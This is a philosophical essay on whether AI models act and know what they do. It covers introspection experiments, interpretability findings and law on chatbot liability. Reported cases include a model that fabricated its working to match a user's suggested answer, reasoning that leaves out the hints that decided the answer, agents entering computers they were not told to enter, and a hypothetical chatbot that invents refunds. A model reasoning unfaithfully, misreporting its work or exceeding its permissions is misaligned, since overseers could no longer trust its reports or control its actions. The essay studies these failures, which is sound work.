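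Collins used to criticize programs whose makers replaced socialisation with rules extracted from human experts. He now says that language models undergo something much closer to human socialisation, because they embed themselves in human language. This view still ties polimorphic tasks to social knowledge, but a machine might acquire some of that knowledge, so the boundary between people and machines is no longer fixed.

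Collins argues that models still lack *primary socialisation*, which takes place at home before a child can read. Parents call the same rattle a rattle every day. Collins speculates that this teaches a child that the world is stable and some statements are true, and that a moral sense begins there. A model starts at about the stage when schoolchildren learn written language, with an internet full of conflicting opinions. Its developers try to socialise it afterwards by rewarding the answers they prefer. Collins thinks that a baby born able to read and introduced to the world in the same way wouldn't form a stable picture of it either, and he uses this example to argue that consciousness is not the issue. He allows that future systems which understand speech and recognize objects might acquire something equivalent to a childhood.

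The account of the nursery is speculation, as Collins says, and we can't use it to predict which letters a model will get wrong. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which he wrote with Simon Thorne and two other colleagues, sorts the failures of language models into thirteen kinds and gives an example of each. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes one tendency, a "response imperative", which leads models to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. In the widow's case, the model might invent a fishing trip the brothers took together. A memory like that would suit a letter to a brother, but she shouldn't include it because the trip never happened. The examples don't show how often each failure happens, though, and people who write to the bereaved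 also claim to remember more than they do.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested whether models notice a change of context that nobody has written about. They started from the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and each of the other two holds a goat. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and shows a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, because the car still has a 1/3 chance of being in A and so a 2/3 chance of being in B. Collins and Thorne then asked what the contestant should do if the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. Survivors may well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. The chance of a goat is 2/3 in A and only 1/3 in B, so a contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, or take the goat in C if the rules allow it.

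Collins and Thorne put the question to 20 language models in late April 2025. The answer was to switch in all 20 cases, and no answer included the possibility that the survivors might want the goat. Collins and Thorne also received 14 human replies and used 10. The people who wrote those 10 all mentioned that a goat might be worth more than a car, though some of them got the probabilities wrong.

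The comparison somewhat favours the humans, who first received an explanation of the original puzzle and its solution, so the apocalypse stood out as the one new element. The models were given only the question. Two of the four rejected human replies gave an answer without reasons, and one of those was a plain "yes", which was also the models' answer. The other two disputed the original solution. Even so, the humans' score of at least 10 out of 14 is far above the models' none out of 20. It would be more interesting to know whether the models failed because they lacked social understanding or because the familiar puzzle led them to give the familiar answer. Collins and Thorne call the second kind of failure *overshadowing*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that a cat would be alive after a day in a box, although the question said that the cat was dead when it went in. Many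 people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, giving a number although they know that it was Noah.

Collins and Thorne expect later models to handle the apocalypse correctly because people will have written about the puzzle or developers will have corrected the answer by hand. They give the same explanation for an earlier variant, in which the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT failed it in 2023 and later passed. Their explanation is hard to test because it credits every improvement to human writing. It also fits less easily with one of their own cases. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. The model handled this perfectly, though it is unlikely that anyone had written about it, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did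 so remains a puzzle. A fairer test would use many new, unpublished variants and give people and models the same introduction. It would also use current models, since newer ones have replaced those of April 2025.

Their larger claim is about knowledge that never gets written down. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor. They decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper seemed to them typical of cranky attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups that a language model can't join. Collins calls this shared knowledge *collective tacit knowledge*.

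Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if it represents the rule implicitly and that representation affects its behaviour. For example, an adding machine may tacitly know the rule for carrying if one mechanism handles the carry in every sum, but a machine that looks up each total in a stored list does not, even if it gives the same answers. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets Budding against Collins and Thorne, but the two positions are compatible, because a model might have rules built into its internal workings and still not know which papers a group of physicists would ignore.

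Collins and Thorne conclude that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models, because models seem to get cleverer only as people write more down. But people also get most of what they know from others. Collins himself compares a person to a thermometer dipped in a liquid, because her fluency in a language depends on the society around her, and says that most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from groups. Collins and Thorne notice the difficulty but decline to discuss whether growing understanding in humans might consist of this kind of absorption. If it does, the fact that a model learned what to write to an estranged brother from other people's letters can't show that it only mimics, since the widow learned this from other people too.

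## Whether a machine's own account of what it does counts

People learn from others how to explain what they do as well as how to do it. A child who adds 36 and 59 says "I carried the one" because a teacher taught her the phrase along with the method. A language model trained on a vast number of such explanations can produce one too. If being an agent involves being able to describe one's own actions, a machine that describes what it is doing may have something that a pocket calculator lacks. But the description may also be just another output, with no more authority than the word "adding" printed by a program because a programmer included it in the code.

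Researchers have begun to compare what models write about themselves with what happens inside them, for example when a model adds 36 and 59.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It found that when the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once, rather than working column by column as the clerk does. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other finds only the last digit. The model has memorised, as most people have, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

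When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. By their account, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately acquired through training a method of adding that nobody had written down.

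Such paths are hard to find, because each of a model's basic units usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a *replacement model*, which approximates the original but consists of 30 million *features*. Many of these become active for one recognizable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given text, the researchers traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as a graph. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the technique. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested it by changing features in the original model. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the graph showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento.

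The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does, so we can't rule out another path that resembles carrying. The graph for the sum also traces only how the model produced the answer, 95, so it doesn't show what produced the sentences about carrying.

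The path for the last digit is better established, because the same feature was also active when nobody had asked for a sum and the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

### Reasons worked out backwards

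A wrong account of how a sum works may do no harm, but an account can also be wrong about why the model gave its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but internally it had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model found 8 and gave the correct answer whatever the user had suggested.

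In its written steps, the model gives the 0.8 as the reason for the 4, but it had worked backward from the 4 to get the 0.8. A student could do the same by looking up the answer and inventing the working, but she would know she had done so.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for mismatches between a model's account and what determined its answer without tracing features inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore usually have been wrong about what decided those answers. However, leaving out a hint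 is not the same as denying it, and newer models have since replaced both.

### Concepts put in from outside

Conversation alone can't show whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state, because the model could be imitating what people have written about their inner lives. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal state and checked whether the statements changed with it.

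As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The remaining pattern roughly represented bread. He then added it to the model's activations in a different conversation, where he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

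A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept and wrote coherently. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best place and strength. It and Opus 4 did better than Anthropic's other models. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Most trials with an injection failed, some of them oddly. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

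Lindsey considered more mundane explanations for the model's reports of injected thoughts. An injection might make the model more inclined to answer yes to any question, but it did not answer yes more often when he made the same injections during unrelated questions whose answer was no. Or the model might claim to detect a thought because that let it talk about the concept. He therefore invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported the injection in 9 of 50 trials. However, the prompt's explanation of injected thoughts did matter. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the injected concept.

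Lindsey also set out four conditions a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspection. It must be accurate, which the story about carrying the one is not. It must depend on the state it describes, whereas a model may correctly say that it is a language model only because its developers trained it to. The state must affect the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, which Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly.

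### What the models detect

Experiments on other models have confirmed that they can detect a concept injected into their internals, but not that they can identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, Qwen reported it in up to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 32%, depending on where in the model the concept was injected. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the models could read the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should at least have been close to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess a common, concrete word.

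The experiment's controls show that a yes from the model needs careful interpretation. At a setting where the test otherwise worked well, Qwen with a thought injected reported on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to these control questions, but some of those yeses may have the same cause.

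*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports no false alarms. The models tested detected injections best when they answered as the helpful assistant that later training teaches them to play, which suggests that the ability comes mostly from that training.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and nobody altered its activations. Two models that could distinguish injections from ordinary trials, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. They may therefore be reacting to anything unusual. These results don't show that a model couldn't learn to tell the difference,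 and Singh and colleagues don't claim that they do.

In one experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A re-examination of the experiment found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well. An outsider who can predict a model's state equally well from the same text has no reason to rely on the model's self-report.

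Even if a machine detected changes to its internal states perfectly, its reports of them might mean little. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measurement passes a threshold. The message would be reliable and would be caused internally by the state it reports, but a smoke alarm works in the same way.

In all these experiments, researchers ask the model about something they did to it. Noticing an injected concept is like noticing without looking that one's knee is bent. Moran thought that example a poor guide to the kind of knowledge Anscombe had in mind. Noticing injected concepts may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to know what it is doing.

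### Whether the model meant to say "bread"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Anscombe's "Why?", because it asks about something the model apparently did. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before it could answer, he wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply, a technique called *prefilling*. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

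Then he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, as though the model had been about to say the word. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended more often, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word had less effect. Injecting "bread" only after the reply also had less effect, which rules out a mere bias toward the word at the moment of judging. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had made it misread the text. He concluded that the model judges a word both by how well it suits the sentence and by comparing it with what the model had been going to say.

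G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the model had largely settled on one before it wrote its first word. If the researchers began its reply with "Haggis is", the model could report that someone else had written those words. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores when asked to describe haggis, and it no longer reported interference. Across five topics, the model had put the probability of interference between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them. The reverse change could make the model disown an answer it had freely given.

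The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer. The model seems to make the comparison only when it is about to report. This needn't count against the report, because people don't constantly go over their reasons while they act either. The man at the pump may not think about what he is doing until somebody asks him.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least, Lindsey and colleagues found stored plans that affect what the model goes on to write. It would be a more serious problem if the plans had no connection to the writing. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". Changing these features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other points had no effect. Similarly, Newstead's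 teacher knows what she is going to write before the chalk moves. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

Anscombe noted that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. A language model's predictions determine what comes next in its reply, so the stored state can function as a plan, even if one could object that it is only a prediction. Whether that makes it an intention depends partly on what happens when the reply and the plan don't match.

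The evidence from longer and more ordinary texts is messier. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the other side. When asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on the position of the inserted text. It never disowned its own text. With more helpful prompts, the highest figure rose to 95%, though warning models in advance also led them to disown more of their own text.

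The models' judgements depended a good deal on superficial signs, such as writing style and leftover formatting codes. In programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. A programmer who remembers writing a program can say she wrote it without knowing whether it runs.

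### People who defend a choice they didn't make

People also give mistaken accounts of themselves. The shoppers Newstead discusses come from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Fifty-two people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, then explained their choice. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

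In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, such as one that asked them to name a detergent. Some pairs were meant to bring a particular answer to mind, as "ocean" and "moon" were for Tide. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Lindsey's model did something similar when it invented a reason for "bread". Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and instead give whatever reason would usually make sense. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models' guesses about apples to this account.

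In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of 354 such trials, and on no more than 26% when later reports of suspicion were included. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face. One man praised a woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

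*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted the procedure for fifteen language models. A model chose between two responses, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Unlike the participants in 2005, who no longer had the photograph they had chosen in front of them, the model could look back at its real choice in the conversation. Because a model might accept the false statement only out of deference to the user, the researchers also ran trials in which they described the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider.

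A person with choice blindness adopts the wrong preference and defends it. Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite when they invented a whole earlier reply for Claude Opus 4.5. On 28% of trials, the model returned to its usual preference but claimed the invented reply as its own.

Neither kind of human mistake leads anyone to conclude that people don't act. The woman with the stockings knew she was choosing a pair. The participants with the photographs were wrong about something closer to the action, since the face they described was not the one they had picked. But the experimenters looked for unimportant choices between things that were hard to tell apart. If people made the same mistake about which house they had bought, we would have much more reason to doubt that they had known what they were doing.

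### Knowing what one is doing and knowing how it works

Practical knowledge, which an agent has of its own action without observing itself, covers what the agent is doing and why, but not the mechanism. The clerk knows that she is adding, but not how her brain produces 15 from six and nine. If neuroscientists discovered that one part of her brain estimates the total while another fetches the last digit, she wouldn't have to take back her claim that she was adding up the invoice. By the same reasoning, Claude's mistaken account of carrying the one doesn't show that it wasn't adding 36 and 59.

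This defence is more limited than it seems, because when the clerk says "I carried the one", she is describing something she did on the paper for a reason, not the mechanism behind it. If she had instead rounded 59 up to 60, added 36 and taken one away, her statement would be wrong about her own action, not about her brain. The model's answer is the same sort of claim, about a step that, as far as the researchers could see, never took place. A person who sees at a glance that the total is 95 can say that she just saw it, and a similar answer from the model would have been better.

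The model's answer is therefore inaccurate as a report of carrying. But "I was adding 36 and 59" could still be true, and the model could have known it. That would meet Davidson's weaker requirement, that an agent know what it is doing under at least one description. The report of carrying could also be correct on another occasion, if the model wrote the sum out in columns and put a small 1 above the tens.

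In the *Polymer* case, a mechanism inside the model added 36 to 1959. But if somebody had asked what the model was doing, the right answer would have been "completing a reference", and it would have been strange to say "adding". Likewise, a person who knows a timetable by heart can say when the next bus is due without setting out to do a sum.

The cosine problem counts more heavily against the model because the mistake there concerns the reason. The model's text implies that it found the cosine and then multiplied it by five, but it fitted the cosine to an answer it already had. Someone who does this on purpose is acting, under the description "making the working agree with 4". Whether the model was acting under that description depends on whether it could have said so, and the reason in its text was different. People sometimes deceive themselves in the same way, so one such case doesn't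 settle the matter.

### Failures that would count

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to pay its invoices, and the agent writes that it is paying only those under £500. It then pays one for £700, and an accountant points this out. The agent might treat the payment as the mistake and try to get the money back, as the shopper changes what is in the basket. Or it might leave the payment alone and write that it is paying invoices under £1,000, as the detective corrects his list. Anyone might revise the description once, perhaps because the first version was careless. If an agent always did so, its description would be only a report of its behaviour, and an accountant with access to the payments could write one just as good.

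It would be much worse than a wrong story about carrying if an agent's description of what it does had no connection with its behaviour. Researchers could test for this by editing the agent's stated plan to see whether its payments changed, and by interfering with the payments to see whether the agent treated the changes as errors. If neither made any difference, and this held for simple descriptions such as "paying invoices" as well as detailed ones, there would be no description under which the agent was acting. Its words would be like the sounds made by the people Wittgenstein imagined, whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions.

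A machine's correct report of what it did doesn't prove that it acted, because the report can be an imitation. People who have just added two numbers generally say that they were adding, so a model that copies them will usually be right, even if its statement has no connection with its calculation. Lindsey requires the report to depend on the state it describes, which is meant to exclude imitation, but a smoke alarm also meets this requirement. Practical knowledge also requires that what the agent takes itself to be doing helps determine what it does.

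The experiments show parts of such a connection. In the "rabbit" experiment, a plan shaped what a model wrote, and in the "haggis" experiment, a plan determined whether a model claimed its reply as its own. But the experiments used different models and very short texts. To show the whole connection, researchers would have to follow a single plan through a task of many steps and show that both the work and the model's account of it depended on that plan. Even then, Baker could ask whether the "I" in that account was more than a name.

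Having learned its explanations from people doesn't by itself disqualify a model's account of what it does. When a child first says "I carried the one", she may only be repeating her teacher. The phrase becomes a report of what she did when she can use it, for instance to find a mistake. If she gets 85 and the teacher marks it wrong, she looks above the tens column for the 1, sees that she left it out, and writes 95.

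## What depends on calling a machine's output an action

AI agents pay invoices and make promises to customers, and some have got into computers that nobody told them to enter. Afterwards people want to know who is to blame, who has to pay, and what they may do to the machine. These are questions about moral responsibility, law and moral status, and they can have different answers. We can wrong a baby, but nobody blames a baby for breaking a vase or holds it to a contract. A company can make contracts and be sued, yet few would say its owners wrong the company itself when they close it down. Whether machines act might therefore matter a great deal for one of these questions and hardly at all for another.

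### Blame and correction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she helped cause it, could have considered the consequences, and was free to choose what she did. Computers can make these conditions hard to establish. In the 1980s a radiation treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence were among the causes, and the researchers who studied the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

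Hardly anyone would say that the Therac-25 acted, so it can be hard to find someone to blame even when a machine doesn't seem to act. We can call a machine's output an operation and still not know which person should answer for it. Blame is even harder to assign when programs learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the less people can control a machine's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it, and he called the result a *responsibility gap*.

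*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) responds to this kind of problem by separating accountability from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it does these things depends on how much detail our description includes. An agent is a moral agent if what it does can be good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states. They compare such systems to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and another dog can wreck a sofa, and we correct or punish dogs without generally holding them morally responsible. A program can be accountable in the same way, because people can modify or delete it even when they can't work out how to divide the responsibility among its makers.

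Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's conduct by whether measurable quantities stay within a threshold. Suppose a hospital program adjusts its rule for dosing patients as their results come in, and the threshold is the maximum safe dose. By their definition, the program is morally good if it never exceeds that dose and evil if it exceeds it once. Somebody else chose what to measure and where to set the limit, and the program need not know the limit exists. The dosing fits the definition of an operation, since someone other than the program decides whether it has gone right. A machine can therefore be a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense without performing any action in Anscombe's sense.

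Describing a program at different levels of detail can also lead to different judgments about it. A nurse sees a program that changes doses with experience, while its designer may see a fixed table that determines every change. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, gives the designer's view more weight. It concludes that an agent whose table can't be modified is not a moral agent, and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The first conclusion is sensible, but the second goes too far if it means that nobody else can be responsible. A designer who built in the right dose limit is not to blame for harm caused by the hospital switching that limit off.

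*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* refuses to separate accountability from moral responsibility, and argues that praise and censure make sense only for conscious beings. Censuring a program is certainly odd. A dog minds being scolded and may behave better next time, whereas deleting a program leaves nothing to behave better. Holding a program accountable in this way resembles taking a faulty lift out of service, which engineers do without blaming the lift. It is useful to be able to do that before anyone has settled who was at fault, but we don't need a new class of moral agents to justify it.

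### Johnson's landmine

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, agreed that computers belong within morality but denied that they are moral agents. On the standard account she described, an action we can judge morally starts with an agent's beliefs, desires and *intending to act*. These cause an outward movement, which has an effect on someone it can help or harm. She thought computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about inner states, because they have no mental states and, even if they had some, would lack an intending to act.

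In Johnson's example, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, who seems about to do something terrible, and both can reach a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson said the difference lies in John's intending to act, which came from his freedom.

She admitted that this freedom is somewhat mysterious and that we have no way of knowing whether an unpredictable computer has anything like it. Those admissions support doubt about whether computers can be moral agents, yet she concluded that they never can be.

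Another part of Johnson's argument doesn't depend on freedom. A child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Neither the designer of the mine nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why an armed mine was in the field. Johnson therefore held that the mine, unlike a falling rock, is not morally neutral, although it isn't an agent either. She took the same view of a program that somebody releases to infect vulnerable computers and that learns better ways of getting in. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but to her this means only that they took a risk. She considered the program part of an action, together with its designer and user, but not an actor on its own.

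This is a better answer to the responsibility gap than deleting the program. A man who keeps a tiger can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom it would bite, and people who release a program knowing they can't predict it are in a similar position. But Johnson doesn't explain how to divide the blame among designer, seller and user, so the problem of the Therac-25 remains.

Her point about risk would also hold if machines did act. Someone who gives his car keys to a drunk friend takes a risk, even though the friend is an agent and does the driving. If an AI agent turned out to act in the fullest sense, the people who deployed it would still be responsible for deploying it, though the agent might also be to blame.

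That party would need abilities beyond pursuing a goal. Dennett thought that a computer could be morally responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as HAL does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson assumes that people might well be able to build machines with the capacities of a moral agent, but argues that they have no good reason to. Other critics object that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. But besides punishing a person who has done wrong, we want her to admit it and put it right. An AI agent that recognizes a payment as its own mistake and tries to recover the money does some of this, but it can't repay a loss with its own money.

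### Electronic agents and the law of contract

American contract law has dealt with automated sales since long before language models, without deciding whether machines act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual.

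The definition contains both "agent" and "action", but the drafters wrote in a comment that an electronic agent is a tool and that, because a tool has no volition, whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. Only a "person" can be a party to a transaction under the Act, a term that covers human beings, companies and government agencies, but not machines.

Automated sales had raised a puzzle, because a contract normally requires both parties to show that they agree. In the drafters' example, a customer orders books from Bookseller.com and the website confirms the order without anyone at the shop knowing, so it is unclear who agreed to sell. In another example, a carmaker's computer orders parts and a supplier's computer accepts, with no human involved on either side. Ohio's version of the rule, which Trellis reproduces, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual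 was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms.

On Davidson's account of action, a man who flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar has still done both things. Similarly, a bookseller who sets up her website to sell books at the listed prices sells each book a customer buys there, even while she is asleep, and the website's operation is part of her action.

This explanation is harder to apply to an AI agent that negotiates. Suppose the bookseller tells one to get rid of her old stock on good terms, and it offers a customer free delivery for ten years. She never chose that term, even in general. If the AI agent is only a tool, the general rule still makes her responsible for the result. If a human employee had made the offer, she could argue that he had no authority to make it, though she might lose if the customer reasonably thought he did. She can't argue this about a tool,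 because a tool has no authority to exceed. Treating the machine as something that acts on her behalf could therefore give her a way out of the contract and leave the customer worse off.

The drafters at the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed that electronic agents would stay within preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that artificial intelligence would one day let them act "autonomously, and not just automatically". In that case, they wrote, courts might interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognize the new abilities. They didn't explain what should follow, so a court could hold that a program that learns is still its user's tool, or it could borrow rules from the law on human agents. They also left the question of when an electronic record counts as a particular person's to other law. The principle that people are bound by the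 machines they use is clear enough, but the Act doesn't specify its limits.

### The airline's chatbot

A customer can also lose money by relying on a machine's output. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned such a loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week, but got no refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

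Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so it had to pay.

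The outcome of the case didn't depend on whether chatbots are agents, though people sometimes describe it as a ruling that they aren't. If an employee had given the same wrong answer over the telephone, the employee would certainly have acted, and Air Canada would still have had trouble escaping liability. The airline's argument covered human representatives as well as the chatbot, so if it had succeeded, it would have excused the airline from liability for both.

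The award contains two addition errors. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together, which is the total Moffatt had used. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reduced it to $1,630.36, the figure one gets by forgetting to carry a one. To find what the outward flight would have cost at the reduced fare, the tribunal added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and got $474.23 instead of $464.23. Both errors favoured the airline, and the damages of $650.88 should have been $670.88. These were errors in the tribunal's own reasoning, and the tribunal member could recognize them as his if someone pointed them out. The chatbot's error, by contrast, became the airline's because the airline had put the chatbot there and failed to check it.

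In 2025 California passed Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as showing that the harm was unforeseeable. Legislators could pass this law without denying that AI systems act autonomously.

The description matters more where liability depends on what somebody knew or intended. The tribunal needed to find only carelessness. Suppose instead that a chatbot invents refunds because customers who expect one buy more tickets, and that nobody at the airline knows. A charge of deliberate fraud would usually require a defendant who knew the statements were false. The chatbot can't be a defendant, so the charge would lack one whether we say that the chatbot lied or that it merely produced a false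 sentence. A court could still ask whether the managers were careless.

### Whether agency is enough for moral status

A being has *moral status* if we owe it some consideration for its own sake. The usual argument that animals have moral status is that they can feel. If a machine had to be conscious to have moral status, we could judge its status without deciding whether it acts.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that *robust agency* is enough for moral status without consciousness, and a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have such agency. Robust agency here means, roughly, setting and pursuing goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps with the ability to reflect on those states as well. The paper argues that a realistic chance of wronging somebody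 is already a reason to take precautions.

This argument applies only to a system that has ends of its own, which other people can frustrate. Being an agent in the wide sense isn't enough, because that sense includes acid, and we owe acid nothing. Having a goal that an observer can identify isn't enough either, since the triangle heading for a magenta balloon has one. The system doesn't need the clerk's ability to say what she is doing, since a dog that wants its ball has ends of its own without giving reasons. That ability is required only if we adopt the more demanding version, which includes reflection.

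A machine could therefore have moral status without being responsible for anything. Spiegel suggests that artificial agents with intentions might have a moral status similar to that of infants and complex sentient animals, which have intentions but aren't moral agents. But infants and those animals also feel pain, so the comparison doesn't show that intentions give them their status. A being that has goals but feels nothing would be a better test, but we have no familiar example that people agree on.

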